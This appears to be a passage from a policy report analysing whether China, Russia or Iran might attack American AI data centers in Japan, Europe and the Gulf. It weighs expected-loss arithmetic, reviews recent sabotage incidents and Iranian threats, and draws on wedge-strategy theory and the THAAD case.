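China could also wait and strike after Japan had joined, when the aircraft would have dispersed and the defenses would be ready. If that later strike would prevent only 20 percent of the loss, the expected loss from waiting would be j × 0.8 × L, and an immediate strike would be better only if j were above 75 percent. Beijing has more reason to wait when a late strike would be nearly as effective as an early one, so dispersed airfields and quick repairs have a political use as well as a military one.

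The calculation leaves out a middle course in which Japan lets American forces fight from its bases but keeps its own forces out of the war, as in the standard CSIS war game. China would then have to decide whether disabling the bases was worth bringing Japan's forces into the war. It could attack only American units and say it had no quarrel with Japan. At Quemoy in 1958 it did the opposite, shelling an American ally but sparing American ships. But few Japanese governments could treat missile strikes on Japanese soil as an attack on the United States alone.

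### Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan

Japanese leaders had long avoided saying in public what Japan would do in a war over Taiwan. On November 7, 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in parliament that Japan might use force if China moved against Taiwan in a way that threatened Japan's survival. She was referring to a 2015 law that allows the government to use force when an attack on a close partner creates a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, even if nobody has attacked Japan itself.

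China demanded that Japan's prime minister retract the remarks about Taiwan. According to the timeline in The Straits Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* (2026), Beijing advised its citizens against traveling to Japan, warned of a "crushing" defeat if Tokyo intervened, and moved to renew a ban on Japanese seafood. In December, Japan said that Chinese fighters had twice aimed targeting radar at its aircraft near Okinawa, but Beijing disputed this.

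In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japanese military users. The next month it extended the ban to 20 Japanese organizations and put 20 more under closer scrutiny. Chinese customs data for June showed no shipments to Japan of gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium, minerals that manufacturers use in electronics, magnets and other advanced products. Japanese companies increasingly complained of shortages.

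Takaichi tried to limit the meaning of her remarks without withdrawing them. In January she said that Japan would not automatically fight if China and the United States clashed over Taiwan, but that abandoning American forces could undermine the alliance. On November 19, 2026, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, she said there had been "absolutely no change" in Japan's position since 1972, when Tokyo said it understood and respected Beijing's view that Taiwan is part of China. She shook hands with President Xi Jinping but, unlike President Trump, had no formal meeting with him, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s position on Taiwan has not changed, PM Takaichi says* (2026).

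Beijing did not accept this as a retraction. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman said that Japan had to honor its commitments in its actions as well as its statements, according to *Takaichi claims to stick to bilateral diplomatic document with China* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Japan's government plans to approve new versions of its three main security documents in December, which could cause another dispute between the two governments.

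China has treated Japan and the United States differently during the dispute. Under an extended trade truce with Washington, it has suspended many of its export controls until January 10, 2027, but its separate restrictions on Japan remain in force. A Global Times commentary, *Time for Takaichi to retract her erroneous ‘survival-threatening situation’ remarks* (2026), told Tokyo to take note of a joint declaration that the Chinese, Russian and American leaders had issued in Shenzhen. China seems to be trying to divide the two allies, although it also has its own reasons to want a truce with its largest rival.

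Takaichi's remarks could affect Chinese planning in opposite ways. If Beijing now thinks Japan is more likely to fight, it should expect greater losses in a war over Taiwan and be less willing to start one. But if it decides on war anyway, it has more reason to strike Japan first. In the earlier example, raising j from 0.7 to 0.8 increases China's lowest expected loss from 0.56 × L to 0.6 × L and changes its best option from waiting to attacking at once. Her later statement that Japan would not join automatically may have reduced this danger, if Beijing believed it.

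### Where a data center would fit

Several American cloud companies have operated in Japan for years and are expanding there. In 2024 Amazon announced plans to invest 2.26 trillion yen, then about $15 billion, by 2027. Microsoft promised $2.9 billion over two years and Oracle more than $8 billion over ten. The investments were mainly meant to serve cloud and AI customers in Japan. The totals include much besides AI chips, so they do not measure how much advanced computing Japan hosts.

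The PLA writings that the Stimson researchers quote are about air bases, and the US Army's account of the target order starts with military headquarters and networks. Adding commercial data centers to either list is an inference, but a plausible one, since an attacker could describe a cloud that runs military software as part of an information system, or one that supports logistics as part of a support system. Iran made a similar argument about Amazon in March 2026, with little evidence of what the damaged buildings were used for. Japan's government also buys cloud services from American companies for its own administration.

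China might also attack data centers in Japan to frighten the public and weaken its confidence. The U.S. Department of Defense thinks China might strike political and communications infrastructure in Taiwan for that purpose. In Japan, an attack that interrupted banking and payments would affect many people at once. But China would want Japan to stay out of the war, and frightening the public with missiles is more likely to make Taiwan surrender than to keep Japan out.

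China's decision on whether to strike the bases therefore largely determines whether it would attack the data centers. If China spares Japan in the hope that it will remain neutral, hitting an American data center would end that hope and leave every runway open. In the example with j at 0.7, the strike would raise China's expected loss from 0.56 × L to 0.8 × L, even if China could still strike the bases later. A data center becomes a plausible target only after Beijing has accepted a war with Japan, when hitting one more building would add little to the political consequences.

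Even then, China would have better uses for its missiles in the first weeks. The Rocket Force would have to hit the runways repeatedly to keep them closed, and each missile fired at a data center would leave one fewer for that. Destroying chips that train a future model would not stop American aircraft that month. A site running military work would be a more valuable target, but China would have to know which site it was, and the operator might already have copied the work elsewhere.

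China would have more reason to attack data centers in a longer war. Once the air bases were out of action, or the outcome had come to depend on which side could produce more, China might want to damage the economy that supported its enemies. It would then weigh data centers against power stations, ports and factories as targets. Data centers could also stop working without being hit if the war interrupted their power or communications.

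### A peacetime strike to slow AI

China would weigh a strike on a data center in Japan to slow American AI differently in peacetime than during a war with Japan. In peacetime, using the earlier invented values for Japan's treaty, the chance of American retaliation is 0.33 and the harm to China is 50, so the expected loss is 16.5. Japan's own response would add to that loss, and the strike is worth only 4 to China. In a war already under way, the expected loss might be only 2.5, as in the Iranian example. The strike would then yield a net gain of 1.5, but China would do better to fire the missile at a runway if that would gain it more than 1.5.

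In a war over Taiwan, China would therefore have much less reason to fear retaliation for striking a data center in Japan, but it would have fewer weapons to spare. In peacetime it has enough weapons, but attacking would mean starting a war with an American treaty ally to destroy computers that mostly serve Japanese customers. American satellites would detect a ballistic missile launch and show where it came from, so China could not leave the launch site in dispute, as Iran did after the Abqaiq attack.

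A peacetime strike would also spoil the surprise that an attack on the bases depends on. The United States and Japan would disperse their aircraft, move more air defenses into place and probably agree in advance on how to use the bases in a war over Taiwan. Some governments in the region that now hope to stay out of such a war might reconsider. China would have made its most important military plan harder to carry out in order to delay American AI, perhaps only slightly.

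China would have more reason to attack a data center in Japan if it thought a training project there was about to give the United States a decisive lead. No public evidence suggests that Japan hosts such a project. A government that feared one would have more reason to focus on the United States, where most American AI data centers are. Distance does not prevent a cyberattack. The U.S. Department of Defense says that a Chinese hacking campaign called Volt Typhoon gained access to critical infrastructure in the United States, which could let China disrupt the American military in a conflict. An attacker with that kind of access has less reason to choose a target in Japan because it is closer.

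China's conduct toward Japan since November 2025 suggests which methods it prefers in peacetime. It has restricted travel, seafood and minerals, and could watch the reaction to each measure before deciding on the next. The mineral controls can also affect the supply of electronics without a missile strike or a network intrusion, and Beijing can offer to lift them in return for a concession.

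## Sabotage in Europe below the threshold of armed attack

China has pressed Japan mainly with trade restrictions. Western governments accuse Russia of a rougher campaign against the European countries that support Ukraine, in which hired criminals set fires, hackers break into power plants and ships drag their anchors over cables. Russia denies it. If the accusations are broadly right, Russia has long used salami tactics against American allies, with each attack too small to look like a cause for war.

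### Counting the attacks

CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, published in March 2025, reports that Russian attacks in Europe nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The main targets were transport, government, critical infrastructure and industry. Attackers used explosives, blunt or edged instruments such as anchors, and electronic attack.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, keeps a separate dataset of attacks on infrastructure. LB.ua's *Звіт* (2025) gives the IISS count as more than 30 for 2024 and 11 for the first five months of 2025. The reason for the slower pace was uncertain.

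Sabotage increased again after the lull. In November 2026 the IISS reported a 16 percent rise over the year to September, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*. Arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosive devices rose from 4 to 11. Arson's share of all recorded incidents rose from 7 to 16 percent, which implies that the total fell from about 100 to about 90. The IISS apparently recorded slightly fewer Russian operations overall, but more of them were violent. Poland alone had 29 incidents, according to UA.News' *Europe is under threat from Russian sabotage operations*.

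Most of the people who carry out the attacks are unskilled and recruited online. Many of them have criminal records, and some do not know what is in the packages they carry. A smaller group can use bombs with timers, and Russian intelligence officers handle the most important targets themselves.

WTOP News' *Latvia's security service says 2 people set fire to a train* (2026) reported in March that the Associated Press had counted at least 151 incidents since February 2022. The count includes only cases that Western officials have linked to Russia. Such counts depend on what governments notice and disclose, so closer attention may explain part of the rise in recorded incidents.

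### A cable, some drones and a railway

StratNews Global's *Russia's Expanding Sabotage Threatens Europe* lists interference with undersea cables among Russia's methods. On December 25, 2024, the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, as did several telecommunications cables. Finnish police suspected that the Eagle S, a tanker carrying Russian oil, had dragged its anchor across them, and boarded it the next day. NATO sent more ships and aircraft to patrol the Baltic. Finland charged the captain and two officers, who denied wrongdoing, but in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage had occurred outside Finnish waters. Investigators had identified the ship and its crew but had not proved that Russia ordered them to damage the cables.

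The state responsible was much clearer in September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland overnight during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down a few of them. Poland called the incursion a deliberate provocation. Russia's defense ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake. Poland asked for consultations under NATO's Article 4. The alliance sent more aircraft and air defenses to its eastern flank, but no ally struck Russia.

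Two months later an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and the Ukrainian border. Nobody died, but Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the bombers had probably meant to destroy a train. Poland blamed Russian intelligence and accused two Ukrainian citizens, who had already left for Belarus. Poland also closed the last Russian consulate in the country and sent soldiers to guard infrastructure.

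On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked 30 energy sites in Poland and nearly caused a serious power cut during a cold spell, according to *Руските хибридни атаки се засилват. Как ще отговори Европа?*, a Bulgarian article that draws on The Economist. Tusk said the hackers were directly linked to the Russian services.

### Factories that Russia has named as targets

On April 15, 2026, Russia's defense ministry published the names and addresses of European sites that it said made drones or drone parts for Ukrainian strikes on Russia. TASS's *European companies manufacturing drones for Ukrainian army* lists sites in London, Munich, Prague and Riga, among others. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called the ministry's list "a list of potential targets for the Russian armed forces" in a post that Mondo's *(Mapa) Rusko ministarstvo obrane objavilo kartu sa legitimnim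 metama u Evropi* reproduces. The Kremlin's spokesman did not rule out attacks when asked, and the Czech government summoned the Russian ambassador, according to Origo's *Európai fegyvergyárakra csapna le Moszkva?* (2026).

Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova repeated the warning around the beginning of October. She said that factories arming Ukraine should not assume they were safe just because they were outside the country, according to diena.lt's *Rusija*. Andrius Kubilius, the European commissioner for defense, answered that a strike on such a factory on NATO territory would be a case for Article 5.

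Russia does not appear to have openly struck any of these factories, but other arms plants have had suspicious fires and explosions. Western intelligence agencies told The Telegraph in August 2026 that Russia was using local criminal gangs against defense companies, and Fraza's *РФ розпочала хвилю диверсій проти збройових заводів у Європі* mentions possible cases in Estonia, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria and Italy. An attacker can frighten every company on a list with a public threat and then use others to carry out the sabotage.

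None of these officials named a data center. The closest statement to a threat came from Viktor Litovkin, a retired Russian colonel, who said in Sputnik's *Russia Rains Hell on Data Centers, Crippling Ukraine’s Command Chain & Targeting* (2026) that Ukrainian data centers would remain vulnerable to Russian attack even if Ukraine moved them abroad. Sputnik is Russian state media, but Litovkin does not speak for the government.

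### Data centers in Ukraine, Russia and Lithuania

On September 23, 2026, a Russian attack damaged a data center in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. Russia's defense ministry soon announced strikes on several more. Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex and on other sites. A pro-war Russian blogger complained that Putin had broken an informal red line and freed Ukraine to do the same.

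Also on September 23, masked men in Poland poured flammable liquid over the power equipment at a ground station for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink. Polish authorities think the men acted for Russian intelligence. If they are right, Russia targeted communications in two countries that day, using its armed forces in a country it was openly fighting and hired arsonists in a NATO country.

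In October arsonists destroyed three Starlink antennas near Sofia, Bulgaria, and damaged five. On the night of October 18 they reached the grounds of a Vilnius data center owned by the Lithuanian company Delska, which rents space to SpaceX. Lithuania's security services had warned the company beforehand, according to The Insider's *Lithuania reports attempted arson attack on Starlink equipment*. A guard quickly put out the fire, and Starlink service continued uninterrupted.

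Lithuania's prime minister called the attack part of Russia's hybrid war, but The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries* says investigators had not established the motive by October 29. German police had arrested two young men living in Germany for the Bulgarian and Lithuanian fires. Der Spiegel linked suspects in the Polish case to a Turkish gang whose alleged leader had been detained in Russia, then released and given protection there. That link suggests Russian involvement but does not show who ordered the fires. The Straits Times' *Lithuania says attempted Starlink arson was Russia-linked sabotage* reports that Moscow calls the accusations baseless.

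The Vilnius fire is the closest documented case to state sabotage of a data center in a NATO country. The arsonists apparently targeted the antennas, and nobody has shown that they meant to stop the computers. No state is publicly known to have disabled an American company's data center in Europe.

An attacker would have many targets. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have large cloud regions in Europe, and Microsoft said in April 2025 that its expansion would give it more than 200 data centers there. Some of the largest clusters are in Ireland, where data centers used about a fifth of all electricity in 2024. Ireland is not in NATO, and the European Union's mutual-assistance clause, which does cover it, does not bind the United States. The United States therefore has a weaker commitment to defend an American data center in Dublin than one in Frankfurt.

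A cyberattack on these companies might not need to hit systems in Europe. Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) cites the accidental Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 to illustrate how an attack on one supplier could affect many organizations. The fault that caused the outage was in Virginia.

### Why NATO has not responded collectively

Police often first investigate a fire or explosion as an ordinary crime. They may find a link to a foreign intelligence service only after tracing the suspects' contacts and payments, if they find one at all. By March 2026, neither France nor Italy had officially blamed anyone for the sabotage of high-speed railways on the opening days of their Olympic Games. *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026) reports that French authorities seized the tanker Boracay in September 2025 on suspicion that it had helped launch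 drones over Denmark. Such suspicion would be a poor basis for a military reprisal.

Even when the evidence is good, the damage is usually too small to justify a dangerous response. European governments have also struggled to agree on a common response, according to *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (Edwards and Seidenstein, 2025). Most have acted alone, expelling Russian officers, arresting suspects and closing consulates. But in July 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on nine people and four organizations over cyber operations dating back to 2010, according to Babel's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти російської мережі, що здійснювала кібератаки на країни блоку*.

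NATO has tried to make it harder for attackers to stay below the threshold of armed attack by keeping each attack small. At their 2021 summit in Brussels, the allies agreed that significant cumulative cyberattacks might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. NATO's main policy document, the 2022 Strategic Concept, repeats this and adds that hybrid operations, which combine covert, cyber and other methods, could also reach that level. It uses the word "cumulative" only for cyberattacks, so it leaves open whether a series of fires could be counted together in the same way. For both cyberattacks and hybrid operations, the North Atlantic Council, where all 32 members decide by consensus, would have to judge whether the threshold had been reached.

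Adding attacks together also requires evidence about each one. Suppose a state carries out ten attacks, and investigators have a 30 percent chance of tracing each one to it well enough to convince every ally. The chance that they prove at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent

If the allies would act only after five proven attacks, the chance of a collective response falls to about 15 percent. The attacker can be almost certain that someone will expose part of its campaign and still expect no such response.

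These invented numbers are based on each investigation being separate, but one arrest can connect several attacks. Lithuanian police linked the Starlink fires in three countries within weeks. Poland, Germany, Lithuania and Bulgaria then planned a joint investigation, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*. Shared police work can therefore help allies apply a cumulative threshold more than another summit declaration would. The United States would need the same evidence to respond to an attack on an American company, although it would not need NATO's consent.

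### Does restraint invite more attacks?

Seth Jones, who wrote the CSIS report, argues that a defensive response is not enough and that going on the offensive would deter Russia best, according to Meduza's *There has to be a cost* (2025). CEPA's *Deterring Russia's Shadow War* (2026) blames a mismatch between how Russia fights and how the West responds, and warns that limited damage now could lead to unintended escalation later. The rise in bombings and arson supports Jones's view that a defensive response is not enough, and so does the way Russia recruits. When a hired teenager goes to prison, the officer who hired him suffers almost no consequences. In RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska adds that even failed attacks spread fear, use up security resources and test how much a government will tolerate.

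But restraint may have been reasonable if the main aim was to prevent a war, since a government that is losing little from sabotage has reason not to risk one over it. The IISS argues in Newsbomb's *Τα σαμποτάζ της Ρωσίας είναι πιθανό να προκαλέσουν πολύνεκρο περιστατικό στην Ευρώπη* that Russia has tried to make support for Ukraine more expensive without starting an armed conflict. European military aid continued anyway, and defense spending rose 12.6 percent in 2025.

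Both readings can be right, because NATO may be deterring missile strikes while failing to deter arson. This arrangement is weak because Russia does not fully control how much harm its recruits do. If the Polish bomb had derailed a passenger train, the allies would have faced a decision about war that Moscow may not have intended to force. In August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport, and investigators suspect that a second drone hit a DHL aircraft, according to UNN's *Russian sabotage incidents in Europe increased by 16% over the year*. The IISS expects that European governments would be under pressure and possibly divided when responding to a mass-casualty attack.

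### Small outages compared with one missile

A saboteur might interrupt a data center's power, cooling or network connection. Large sites have backups for all three, so many faults would have no visible effect. But if an attacker stopped a training site four times a month, and each outage lasted 12 hours, including the time to restart from the last saved copy of the model, the site would lose 48 of roughly 720 hours, or about 7 percent of its time. A 90-day training run would then take about 96 days.

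A missile strike that closed the same site for six months would cause about 4,300 hours of downtime, as much as 360 of those outages. A saboteur causing four outages a month would need seven and a half years to match it. A rival that wants to slow American AI would therefore achieve much less with small outages than with such a strike.

Temporary outages would do more harm to a data center that serves customers than to one that doesn't. A promise of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, so a single 12-hour outage would break it. Banks and hospitals might then move their work elsewhere or pay for a second supplier. An attacker could thus do much to make a host country look unreliable without destroying anything.

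The harm also depends on how much spare capacity there is. After Ukraine's strikes in October, industry sources estimated that customers were already using nearly 90 percent of Russia's cloud resources. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* reports that Putin ordered private data centers to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for possible government use. With so little capacity free, even a short outage can leave customers unable to find a replacement.

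Sabotage can do as much damage as a missile if a fire destroys equipment that takes many months to replace. But an incident that large would give the host country and the United States much more reason to find out who was behind it. Repeated attacks on one site also give the police more evidence and the owner time to hire more guards, so a saboteur is unlikely to get anywhere near 360 attempts.

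## Pressure on host countries to refuse American data centers

An attacker who burns or bombs a data center may hope that the host's government will choose to stop working with American companies. In October 2026 a senior Iranian politician openly demanded that Gulf governments give no money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of helping to attack Iran. Such a demand is a wedge strategy, an attempt to end the cooperation between a host and its patron.

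### Why threats often push allies together

The political scientist Timothy Crawford developed the theory of wedge strategies in a 2011 article, "Preventing Enemy Coalitions," and a 2021 book, *The Power to Divide*. A state using a wedge strategy may try to keep a hostile alliance from forming, break it up, or reduce cooperation inside it. Iran would achieve the last of these if the UAE kept its American air base but turned away American data centers.

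Crawford argues that inducements usually divide opponents better than threats. In his main example of success, Germany offered the Soviet Union a share of Eastern Europe in 1939, and Stalin stayed out of an alliance with Britain and France. Britain tried to win over Italy in the late 1930s and failed. Threats tend to backfire because a frightened state needs protection, and the obvious protector is the ally the attacker wants it to leave.

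Yasuhiro Izumikawa argued in a 2013 article that governments still use threats, often because they have little else to offer. Threats can also work slowly. According to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Secretary of State Dulles expected American pressure in the 1950s to make China ask the Soviet Union for more help than the Soviets would give. The two countries had fallen out by the early 1960s, though historians disagree about how much American pressure contributed. Threats could divide the Gulf states from the United States in a similar way. In September 2026, Saudi Arabia asked the United States to join the fighting against the Houthis, and Trump refused.

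Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that complying will avert the punishment. Someone ordered to stop walking or be shot has no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway. Threats of attack would therefore persuade a Gulf government to refuse American data centers only if it believed that refusing would make it safer.

### What Iran demanded, and from whom

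Iran's main warnings in 2026 differed in whom they addressed and what they asked for.

| Date | Who issued it | Addressed to | Demand | Threatened target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 11 | Tasnim news agency | Nobody in particular | None | About 30 technology sites |
| March 31 | Revolutionary Guards | American companies and their "Israeli allies" | Stop assassinations | Facilities of 18 companies |
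| April 3 | Military command's spokesman | United States | Do not attack Iran's energy plants | Stargate UAE and other sites |
| September 20 | Joint military command | United States and regional states | Do not attack Iran | American positions and interests in the region |
| October | Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf | Regional governments, funds and firms | Give AI companies that aid attacks no resources | Anyone who helps them |
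| October 12 | Mohsen Rezaei | United States | Do not attack Iran again | American data centers and AI sites in the region |
| November 29 | Mohsen Rezaei | President Trump | Do not restart the war | American data centers under construction |

The March 11 list covered offices as well as data centers, many of them in Tel Aviv and Dubai. *'Enemy technology infrastructure'* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Tasnim chose most of the sites because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services in the region. Tasnim singled out four Google, Oracle and IBM offices in Israel and Abu Dhabi for allegedly serving "military entities." *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran's crosshairs* (Adnkronos, 2026) reports that Tasnim said "the scope of Iran's legitimate targets gradually widens" as the war expands. Tasnim did not tell the companies or their host countries how to get off the list.

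On March 31 the Revolutionary Guards accused American technology companies of helping to locate assassination targets. They warned that from 8 p.m. the next day they would hit one company facility for every assassination in Iran, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). They told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer to evacuate. The threat covered 18 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, but also Boeing, JP Morgan and Abu Dhabi's G42. None of them could stop the assassinations on its own, because the American and Israeli governments decided whom to kill. Two days later the Guards claimed to have hit Amazon and Oracle.

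The April video named Stargate UAE, the first part of G42's campus. According to a Slovenian news report, *To je nova tarča Irana* (2026), Trump had threatened to bomb Iran's energy infrastructure, and the Iranian spokesman promised to retaliate against energy, communications and technology sites with American or Israeli shareholders. The video showed a Google map with the campus hidden, then revealed it. "Nothing is hidden from our sight," the spokesman said. He wanted to deter Washington, and the UAE could do little to satisfy him because it did not control whether the United States bombed Iran.

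In September, Iran's joint command promised "painful" and sustained retaliation for any aggression, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *‘No restraint’ against any aggression* (2026). The command warned regional governments as well as Washington, but asked them only to refrain from attacking.

Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, wrote on X one Sunday in October that "the Persian Gulf Data Authority is coming," according to AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms*. He advised governments, investment funds and firms in the region to provide "no finance, equity, land and energy" to any AI or data company "aiding invasions or killing children." He ended, "Assist them and face our enforcement." *Ghalibaf warns regional states against anti-Iran use of AI*, from the Iranian agency Mehr News, words the final threat as "coercive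 action."

A host could comply with Ghalibaf's demand, which covers the main things Gulf states contribute to American data centers. But he did not name the companies, explain what the new authority would do, or offer anything in return. Gulf governments also had to reconcile his message with warnings from Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Rezaei said Iran would hit American technology sites across the region if anyone attacked it again, according to Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026).

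He repeated the threat on CNN in late November, in his first interview with a Western outlet since taking office in August. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said, as quoted in TASS's *Iran to strike regional AI data centers if US resumes war*. He predicted a crisis in the United States worse than that of 1929, but named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. Stephen N R (2026), writing in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, thought the threat was meant to make a new war look more expensive to Americans by exploiting worries about the money invested in AI (*Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*).

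Ghalibaf's warning was therefore the clearest wedge. Rezaei's threats depended on what Trump did, so a host that turned away new American data centers could still be harmed if Iran struck existing ones. Iran also offered its strongest inducement to Washington. It had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which several Gulf states need for their exports, and offered to reopen it if the United States met seven conditions, including an end to sanctions. Iran could instead have offered a Gulf state safe passage in return for refusing American data centers, which would have been closer to the method Crawford recommends.

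### Builders, tenants and host governments

Investors were worried before Iran made most of these threats. A month into the war, the technology analyst Paul Meeks said that if it lasted a couple of months, investors would have to "reassess just about everything" (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions*). The Gulf had been one of the industry's favorite locations, and Deutsche Bank ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE third and fourth for data centers, after Virginia and Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish for*.

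Construction mostly continued. Seven months after the first strikes, analysts told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, that they knew of no broad work stoppages across more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf. Khazna, G42's data center company, expected Stargate UAE to deliver its first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November. It also announced more than $10 billion of Gulf technology investment by 2030, but only $2 billion of that was new, so the total overstates the company's willingness to take on more risk.

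Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's data centers, said several developers had told him their boards were more cautious about further investment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment thought many companies were waiting to see what happened. EnterpriseAM reported that insurance costs had risen sharply but gave no figure. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to comment or did not reply when EnterpriseAM asked about their plans.

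OpenAI had not signed a lease at Stargate UAE by mid-September, and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). This is the most striking sign of doubt. Construction can continue without the campus's best-known tenant, but someone will have to pay for the machines when it opens.

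No Gulf government is known to have accepted Ghalibaf's demand. In the same week as his post, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote to an American business group, "Our commitments to the United States remain firm," and said that major investments were moving forward. The continued construction is better evidence of the UAE's commitment than the letter, because a government under threat has a strong reason to sound confident.

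The UAE did consider spreading the rest of the campus over smaller, hardened sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presented this as proof that Iran had destroyed the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to build. Iran probably made the project more expensive. But the plan was not final, would not affect the first phase, and would still leave the UAE with American computers, the outcome Ghalibaf wanted to prevent.

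### The war's effects and the threats' effects

Attacks and construction delays would have discouraged investors even if Iran had never published a list of targets. Drones had already disabled two Amazon cloud regions for months, which was reason enough for insurers to raise their prices, whatever Ghalibaf said. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some building materials, and a worldwide rush to build data centers caused other delays. Houthi attacks, which increased in the autumn, forced Saudi Arabia to postpone its main investment conference.

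If the threats had an effect of their own, the companies Iran named should have become more reluctant than others, though this is a rough test. Microsoft was on both March lists and still promised new money in September. OpenAI was not among the 18 companies the Guards named, although the April video threatened the campus OpenAI was supposed to use.

OpenAI was also retreating from places that Iran had not threatened. It failed to close a deal for a data center in Narvik, Norway, and gave up its Stargate project in Britain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. Microsoft and Google took the space instead. OpenAI had cut its infrastructure plans from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion by 2030. These cuts may explain the unsigned lease in Abu Dhabi just as well as the danger of attack does, and the two could reinforce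 each other, because a company that has to drop projects will look first at those with the highest insurance bills.

Most of this evidence also comes too early to measure the effect of Ghalibaf's demand or Rezaei's interviews. Microsoft announced its investment in September, and companies usually take months to change plans of that size. The evidence shows that the strikes, the war and the spring threats together did not stop construction, but it cannot show whether a host will quietly approve fewer American projects in 2027 because of what Iranian officials said in the autumn.

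Even if the threats persuaded no host, they could help Iran by discouraging an American attack, as Rezaei had asked. Trump said in November that he was "highly unlikely" to need to go back to war, but nobody has shown that the danger to data centers influenced him.

### South Korea and the THAAD missile-defense system

China's pressure on South Korea in 2016–17 is a useful comparison because China used no weapons and the outcome is known. In July 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy the THAAD missile defense system to counter North Korean missiles. China wanted Seoul to cancel the deployment, objecting that the system's radar could reach deep into Chinese territory and help the United States track Chinese missiles.

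Beijing put much of the pressure on Lotte, a conglomerate that agreed in February 2017 to give the South Korean government a golf course for the missile battery in exchange for other land. Chinese inspectors soon closed dozens of Lotte's supermarkets in China, mostly for alleged breaches of fire-safety rules, and by September Lotte had decided to sell its stores there. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea in March, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. Beijing never formally announced sanctions, so it could relax the measures later without admitting that it had imposed them.

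The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated that the dispute would cost South Korea about 8.5 trillion won (roughly $7.5 billion) in 2017, or about 0.5 percent of its output, compared with about 0.01 percent for China. South Korean exports to China still grew by about 14 percent that year. Chinese factories needed South Korean memory chips, and Beijing did not restrict those imports.

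South Korea kept the THAAD system. President Moon Jae-in, who took office in May 2017, had criticized the deployment and at first delayed part of it for an environmental review. After North Korea tested long-range missiles and a nuclear device that summer, he allowed the remaining launchers to be installed. At the end of October, his foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that South Korea was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American regional missile-defense network, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a three-way military alliance. These positions became known as the "three noes." The next day, South Korea and China announced that they would repair relations.

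China had failed to get the system removed but had obtained a statement limiting what might follow. Seoul conceded little, describing the three noes as existing policy, although Beijing later treated them as commitments. China did not fully lift its restrictions on group tours until August 2023, which gave other governments a reason to doubt how much they would gain by giving in.

Lotte's position resembles that of a Gulf company that provides land or power for an American data center. Ghalibaf's warning seems aimed at such companies, which care about their own losses and may press their governments to change course. But China had a huge market that it could close and reopen, while Iran, under blockade and with a currency crisis at home, has much less trade to offer or withhold. Iran relies instead on the fear of missiles, and fear of North Korean missiles kept THAAD in South Korea.

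### When refusing would cost a host less than hosting

A Gulf state that expelled American data centers would risk losing access to advanced chips as well as the income from the data centers. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) reports that American officials required G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to remove Huawei equipment and sell their stakes in Chinese technology as a condition of access to those chips, which it calls a "loyalty test." A host that had given up its Chinese suppliers could not quickly go back to them. In July 2026 Washington let G42 and American companies in the UAE obtain advanced chips without export licenses, and it could withdraw that permission if the UAE changed sides.

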